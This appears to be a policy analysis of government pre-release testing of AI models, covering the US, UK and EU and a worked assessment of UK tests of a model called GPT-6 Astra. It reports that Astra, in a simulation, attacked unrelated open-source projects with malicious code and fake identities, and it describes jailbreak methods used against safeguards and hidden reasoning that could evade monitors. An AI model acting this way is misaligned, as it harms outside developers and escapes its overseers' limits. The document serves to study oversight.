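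The answer to each of the four questions about independence is the company. It chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it, and the company's own board receives the auditor's report. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and that arrangement has failed before. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by making independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and creating a board to inspect audit firms. The accord's board committee could fill the role of those independent directors if the committee, rather than the managers, chose the auditor.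 The accord has no equivalent of the other two reforms.

Anthropic has already chosen a monitor that does other business with it. In September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The company later arranged for specialists from Accenture to work inside it and monitor its development practices, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Accenture, a large consulting firm, also sells services built on Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025. Its staff may see much more than a government tester would in a week of remote access, but Accenture has more to lose than that tester if it quarrels with Anthropic.

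Some legislators want to require outside audits. Of three state laws that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, while Virginia has only told its officials to study the idea. Under the federal draft, CAISSI would license and oversee the auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Licensing would help keep auditors independent, because one that wrote flattering reports could lose its licence. But companies could still look for the most lenient licensed firm.

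Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the AP story what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told an audience in November that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. Government testers also don't risk losing a contract with the company they test.

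### What a bad result can legally trigger

The legal consequences of a bad result differ widely between the United States, Britain and the European Union.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer let officials test a model? | No | No | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate it |
| Can officials stop or withdraw a model because of a test? | They have no power made for this, but export controls can have the same effect | They have no power made for this | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
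| What is the penalty for refusing a test? | None | None | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

EU rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can start by demanding documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's API or more direct access, including to source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal warning.

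If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises binding. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The EU's courts can cancel or reduce a fine.

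These powers attach stronger consequences to test findings than American or British law does, but they have gaps. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so a model may reach the public long before an evaluation begins. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is also a political body that negotiates trade with the United States while supervising mostly American companies. Its enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so a claim that "the EU oversees this model" still needs evidence that the Commission has examined it.

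UK AISI can warn the developer, ministers and other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Regulators of banks or medicines could then act within their own fields, but none has general power over the release of AI models. In the United States, the executive order disclaims any power of preclearance, and a bad test result under it obliges neither the developer nor the government to act.

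### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on November 10, 2026, that would change this. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, and could extend the period once by another 30.

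According to MeriTalk, a developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. A bad finding would therefore directly affect the release. The bill also covers more dangers than the executive order's benchmark, but it doesn't cover whether a model stays within its instructions.

If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This rule stops officials from blocking a model by never finishing its review, but it also makes the law depend on the NSA having enough staff to finish on time. Suppose the agency had four teams and each review took a team 45 days. It could finish about 32 reviews a year. If developers submitted 50 models and major updates in that time, about 18 would go on sale without a finished review. A developer might also answer the NSA's questions slowly to use up the time, unless the review period began only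 once its submission was complete.

The bill would do little to make the testers independent. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and the president can dismiss its director, as Trump did in April 2025. One agency would run the tests, interpret the results and write the recommendations that a company would have to follow. Gottheimer defends the bill by saying it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5. The House sent it to two committees. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

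### Repairs after government tests

The best public evidence that voluntary tests change something comes from September 2025, when OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

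UK AISI looked for a different kind of weakness, ways around the safeguards meant to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering changes, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its filters.

Anthropic described similar work with both institutes that month. Government testers got past early versions of its filters by adding false notes claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic fixed some of these weaknesses. In response to one attack, a universal jailbreak (a single method that unlocks many kinds of forbidden help), the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. It did not say how long each fix took.

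These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to tell. They are still better evidence than a statement that a process was productive, because each describes a fault, a change and, in one case, a time. A test that leads to such repairs could have come out differently, and it did change the product. But the repairs are limited evidence, because they cost less than delaying a launch and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop strangers from taking over its customers' accounts.

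### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market, one of the most serious consequences a developer can face, but the government's own testers seem to have had little to do with the decision.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like their 5.1 successors, the two shared one underlying model, and Fable, the public version, had stronger safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access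 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced models.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the partner was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also makes competing models. Its researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

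Anthropic then ran its own comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit code. It names eight, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these findings are right, Amazon's result was poor evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous, because models that nobody proposed to restrict would have produced it too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the public has no independent version of the comparison.

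Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Transformer reports that CAISI also appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer says the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

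On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

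CAISI's findings are hard to fit into this sequence. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its work did not support the ban, and improving them was not an obvious reason to end the ban. CAISI is under orders not to publish and has given no account of its own.

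Without CAISI's tests, the ban would apparently have begun and ended much as it did, so it is poor evidence that those tests protect the public. Officials might reply that they had to act before they understood the problem. If a public model really could have broken into power grids, an interruption of about two and a half weeks would have been minor by comparison, and it did lead to a stronger filter. That is a reasonable argument for an emergency power.

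### Testing without a veto

The repairs of 2025 are evidence that voluntary testing can be useful even when officials have no power to forbid a release. OpenAI closed a serious hole in a day, although CAISI could not have ordered it to. Voluntary testing works when a fault is easy to fix and would hurt the company's own customers. It is much less dependable when the right response would be to postpone a launch by six months while rivals go ahead. Critics who consider voluntary testing worthless without the power to forbid a release are right to want something stronger for that case.

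Government testers could be given more influence without a veto. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't ground an aircraft or change a rule. It publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. A law could give CAISSI the same right to publish and require developers to answer its findings before release. A developer could still refuse to make changes, but customers, insurers and courts would know.

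A veto could even weaken a test. If every serious finding stopped a product worth billions, testers would come under pressure to find nothing serious. European bank supervisors faced this pressure in 2010, when they had no money to rescue banks that failed their stress tests. Developers that now let testers read internal records might offer only what the law required. A range of outcomes like the one De Mooy proposes would reduce the pressure, because testers could report a moderate fault without stopping a launch.

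### The danger of political abuse

Others oppose a veto because politicians could use it to reward friends and punish critics. The administration's quarrels with Anthropic make this a realistic worry. Officials exerted some of this control when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners they had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", and Altman wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

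But officials restricted Mythos and Fable even though the government had no formal veto. They used a law written for exports, gave few reasons and applied no published standard for AI models. The lack of a formal veto therefore did not keep politics out. Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as if an approval process existed.

Anthropic, which lost the most from the order, still accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a statute that sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a statute could require a written finding from the testers before any restriction, the same threshold for every company, reasons that a court can review, and an end date for each order unless officials renew it. The American AI Security Act would set deadlines and tie release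 to the findings, but its choice of tester leaves the testing exposed to pressure from the president.

A record of the technical finding makes political interference easier to prove. In December 2011 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to women and girls of any age. The agency's head said so publicly, and the health secretary overruled her the same day. Sixteen months later a federal judge ordered the government to lift the age limit, calling the secretary's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The statutory process had not prevented the interference, but the judge could compare the scientists' finding with the secretary's decision. Nobody outside government can yet make that comparison for Fable.

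## A worked assessment: the government tests of GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders have more information about the testing of GPT-6 Astra than about that of Fable, at least on the British side. UK AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, and both organizations have published results. OpenAI also submitted the model for American review, but the public knows almost nothing about that review.

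### From first warning to published findings

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. The company's own Preparedness Framework defines a model as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its view the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) calls the assessment preliminary. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed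 Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

OpenAI gave a second reason for caution on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although Astra was not involved. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the company's first for any model. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new controls might prompt ChatGPT users to review a suspicious action, but would stop the task if a program was using Astra through the API.

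OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. UK AISI published its own account on September 28.

Altman called the American review "productive" in early September, but neither he nor the government gave its dates. The executive order allows officials up to 30 days of access. To have had all 30 days before September 3, they would have needed access by August 4, three days before OpenAI's first public warning and only four days after the date on the government's framework. This was possible, since developers may submit unfinished models, but a shorter review fits the dates better.

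### What UK AISI tested

UK AISI wanted to know whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on, so the code spreads to everyone who uses those programs. The institute had seen this happen in July, when agents in one of its own evaluations went beyond their task on the live internet. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model accounted for two of the 19 incidents and another company's models for the rest. UK AISI later published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

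The institute built a simulation for Astra with no access to any real network, in which other language models made up plausible responses to Astra's commands. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. A model that stayed within its limits would keep working on the exercise or give up, while one that did not could attack outsiders over the internet to get help.

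According to OpenAI's system card, Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects that had nothing to do with the exercise. It offered them malicious code and created fake identities to deceive their developers. In some runs it first made useful contributions to win their trust. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

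The model's written reasoning suggests that it often understood the limits. In runs chosen as likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra always considered the scope of its task. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even though in some cases it had recognised that they were automated.

According to The Next Web's report on the institute's September 28 publication, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's higher rate is probably not due to chance, because even if UK AISI had run each model only 100 times, the intervals would be about 21% to 39% and 3% to 13%. But 29.2%, the best-known figure from this work, is well above the range of 9% to 15% for the result in OpenAI's card. The institute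 may have changed the scenario after OpenAI wrote the card, or the two figures may count different runs or different actions, so anyone who quotes either figure should name its source.

#### A test that pointed the other way

OpenAI had run its own test for a similar danger, with the opposite result. It took some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and added a decoy, a part of the surrounding test system that a model could attack to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made none. *Path to Astra* had already described the new model as OpenAI's most aligned yet and far more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope.

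Both results may be correct. OpenAI's decoys were two services inside the test system, whereas UK AISI's simulation offered the whole internet and people to deceive. A model may have learned not to attack the test system and still attack strangers. OpenAI acknowledged in its card that finding no attacks in its own test was limited evidence about other tasks. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the danger UK AISI examined. Socket, a software security company, points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the card included them.

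#### The institute's other results

UK AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and found no instance of it. OpenAI's card does not give the number of runs, so a reader can't work out what rate of sabotage this result rules out. The institute warned that its tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

Other tests examined whether people could still monitor the model by reading its reasoning. On competition mathematics problems solved without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these skills could more easily hide what it was doing. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.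 It reported that it had limited testing time and could not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent, which would have been the most relevant to the attacks.

### What the findings mean for the released product

The 12% and 29.2% figures don't measure how often Astra attacks strangers when customers use it. UK AISI designed its scenario to tempt the model, and few customers ask for help with a nearly impossible hacking exercise. The released product also has protections that the test left out, including the cyber classifiers, if The Next Web's description is right. OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation.

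OpenAI describes gaps in the monitor. It runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but can't pause the work. It also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, so UK AISI's findings about hidden reasoning bear on its reliability. OpenAI's own tests are more reassuring. When the company told Astra to attack the decoy and hide it, a monitor with access only to the reasoning missed some attacks, but one that also had access to the actions caught them all.

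The simulation is another source of doubt about the findings. Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was real and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the findings would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But UK AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task. A model that makes this mistake can do real damage after concluding that nobody could be hurt. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released Astra.

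The findings therefore show that the underlying model sometimes attacks outsiders in a simulation without being told to. They don't show how often the product would do so, or whether it ever has. They do suggest that customers who let Astra work by itself can reduce the risk by writing down which systems it may not touch, since a clearer limit reduced the attacks by about 97% in the simulation. But a 0.4% rate is still too high for a company that runs thousands of such tasks.

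### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI had the British findings by September 3, because it summarised them in the card and the card's change log lists no later addition of them. OpenAI does not say when it received them, so it could have been weeks before the launch or the day before.

OpenAI does not credit any change in Astra to UK AISI's tests, though it does describe changes that followed other tests. It says that its own search for jailbreaks found new ones and that it put fixes in place. When internal and outside testers found weaknesses in "dots", a range of agents it built on Astra later in September, OpenAI changed the rules on when the agents must ask permission and retested some of the scenarios. The lack of a similar statement about UK AISI suggests that its tests led to no changes, but OpenAI may have made some without reporting them.

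OpenAI took substantial precautions with Astra, delaying parts of its development and release, restricting its use for hacking and extending the company's internal monitoring system to customers. But OpenAI attributes these steps to its own evaluations and the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably have taken them without a government test. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dissatisfied with how well that model stayed within its authorisation, a concern closer to what UK AISI examined. But this was a different model, and OpenAI did not publicly credit the institute with the decision.

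### What is known about the American review

OpenAI has been far more open about American testing before. In 2025 it published a detailed account of how CAISI had looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which it called a "preliminary step" into testing the security of agents.

No comparable account exists for Astra. *Path to Astra* does not mention any government test. The system card describes work by UK AISI and by private organisations including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, but names no American agency. The omission may be innocent. The cyber assessments under the executive order are classified, and the White House had told CAISI in June to stop publishing, so OpenAI may have had American findings that it was not free to describe.

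Astra probably meets the government's classified threshold, because OpenAI rated its hacking skills higher than those of any of its earlier models, but outsiders don't know where that threshold is. Even if they knew that Astra met it, they couldn't infer how officials tested the model or what they found.

### The completed table

The table applies the checks to one danger, unrequested attacks on systems outside the task, because that is where the public evidence about government testing of Astra is best. The table would look different for biological weapons or sabotage of safety research.

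| Check | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | **Met.** UK AISI named the danger and tested a pre-release version of Astra | **Unknown.** Altman named neither the version nor the danger |
| Access | **Met.** The testers could read Astra's raw reasoning and reportedly had the cyber classifiers switched off | **Unknown.** Nobody has described what officials could see or change |
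| Time | **Not met.** UK AISI was still studying the effect of the simulation when OpenAI released the model | **Unknown.** The order allows up to 30 days, but the actual dates are private |
| Expertise | **Met.** The institute built the test from real incidents and had experience of similar ones | **Unknown.** Neither the agency nor its specialists are public |
| Detection | **Met.** The test revealed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs | **Unknown.** The order's benchmark measures hacking skill, and officials may or may not have tested conduct |
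| Openness | **Met.** The public can read the results and their main limitations | **Not met.** The public knows only that OpenAI took part and was pleased with the process |
| Independence | **Not met.** No statute protects the institute, and its parent department has an agreement with OpenAI | **Not met.** The White House can remove the head of the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the president can dismiss the NSA Director |
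| Consequence | **Unknown.** OpenAI had the findings by release but credits no change to them | **Unknown.** Altman described changes to GPT-5.6 after government testing, but none to Astra |

The British mark for detection is based on UK AISI's test having raised an alarm, which shows that it can. That doesn't establish a high detection rate for every version of the danger, and a clean result from the same test would have been weaker evidence. The institute's clean result on sabotage would get "unknown" for detection, because OpenAI's card doesn't indicate how often that test catches a model that does sabotage research.

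### Combining the marks

It would be a mistake to add up the marks. The British test has five out of eight, but that doesn't make it 63% substantive. A test prevents harm only if it finds the danger and somebody then acts on the finding, so the two chances multiply:

chance that the test leads to protection = chance of detection × chance of action after detection

Strength on the other checks can't make up for a failure on detection or consequence. Suppose a test detects a danger 90% of the time, but the developer acts on only one finding in ten. The test then leads to protection 9% of the time, and perfect detection would raise this only to 10%. If nobody ever acted on the findings, the test would never lead to protection, however skilled the testers were. Likewise, a government with full power to stop a release can't act on a danger that its testers missed.

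The remaining checks support those two. Scope, access, time and expertise mostly affect a test's mark for detection, so a reader who has already considered them there should not count them again. UK AISI, for example, found the behaviour despite being short of time, but the shortage left the meaning of the finding uncertain.

Openness and independence affect how much outsiders can trust the results. UK AISI depends on OpenAI's goodwill and has weak formal protection, but it still published attack findings that were bad news for the company. Its position therefore gives little reason to doubt those findings, but more reason to be cautious about the clean result on sabotage, which OpenAI would have welcomed.

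A test is a substantive assessment of that danger if it meets both the detection and consequence criteria. If it fails either one, it is not substantive, and confidence based on it is misplaced. If it has failed neither, but whether it meets one of them is unknown, the verdict stays open.

UK AISI's test falls into the last group. It found the danger, and the public can use the finding. But nobody has shown that the finding could have changed what OpenAI released. A minister could therefore truthfully cite the test as useful information about Astra, but not as proof that British testing made Astra safer.

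The public record doesn't show whether the American review could have found a danger in Astra, or whether anyone would have acted on one. A reader's opinion of Astra should therefore stay where it was before Altman spoke. The same record could have followed a thorough review or an empty one, so it supports neither reassurance nor an accusation of theatre. That accusation would need evidence that the answer to at least one of those questions is no. The two American failures in the table don't provide it, because they concern what outsiders can see and who could put pressure on the testers, and a secret, politically exposed review can still be competent. Anyone who cites the review as a reason for confidence should have to fill the gaps.

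### How one new fact would change the verdict

Suppose OpenAI disclosed that it had received UK AISI's findings of 60 attacks in 499 runs in mid-August, and had postponed the launch by a week to add a control against such attacks. The British test's mark for consequence would change to "met", and the test would become a substantive assessment of this danger. If the company instead disclosed that the same findings had arrived on September 2, when it was no longer willing to change the release, the mark would be "not met". The public would still have learned something important from the test, but the test could not have protected anyone before the launch.

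A single fact could be enough to show that the American review failed. If officials revealed that they had run only the classified benchmark of hacking skill, the review would fail on detection for unrequested attacks, though it might still be an excellent test of hacking skill. A favourable verdict would require at least two facts: how officials could have found the danger, and what would have happened if they had. A short notice could supply both by stating, for example, that officials had tested a named version for unrequested attacks over three weeks in August, that it had attacked outsiders in some runs, and that OpenAI had changed the model before release as a result.
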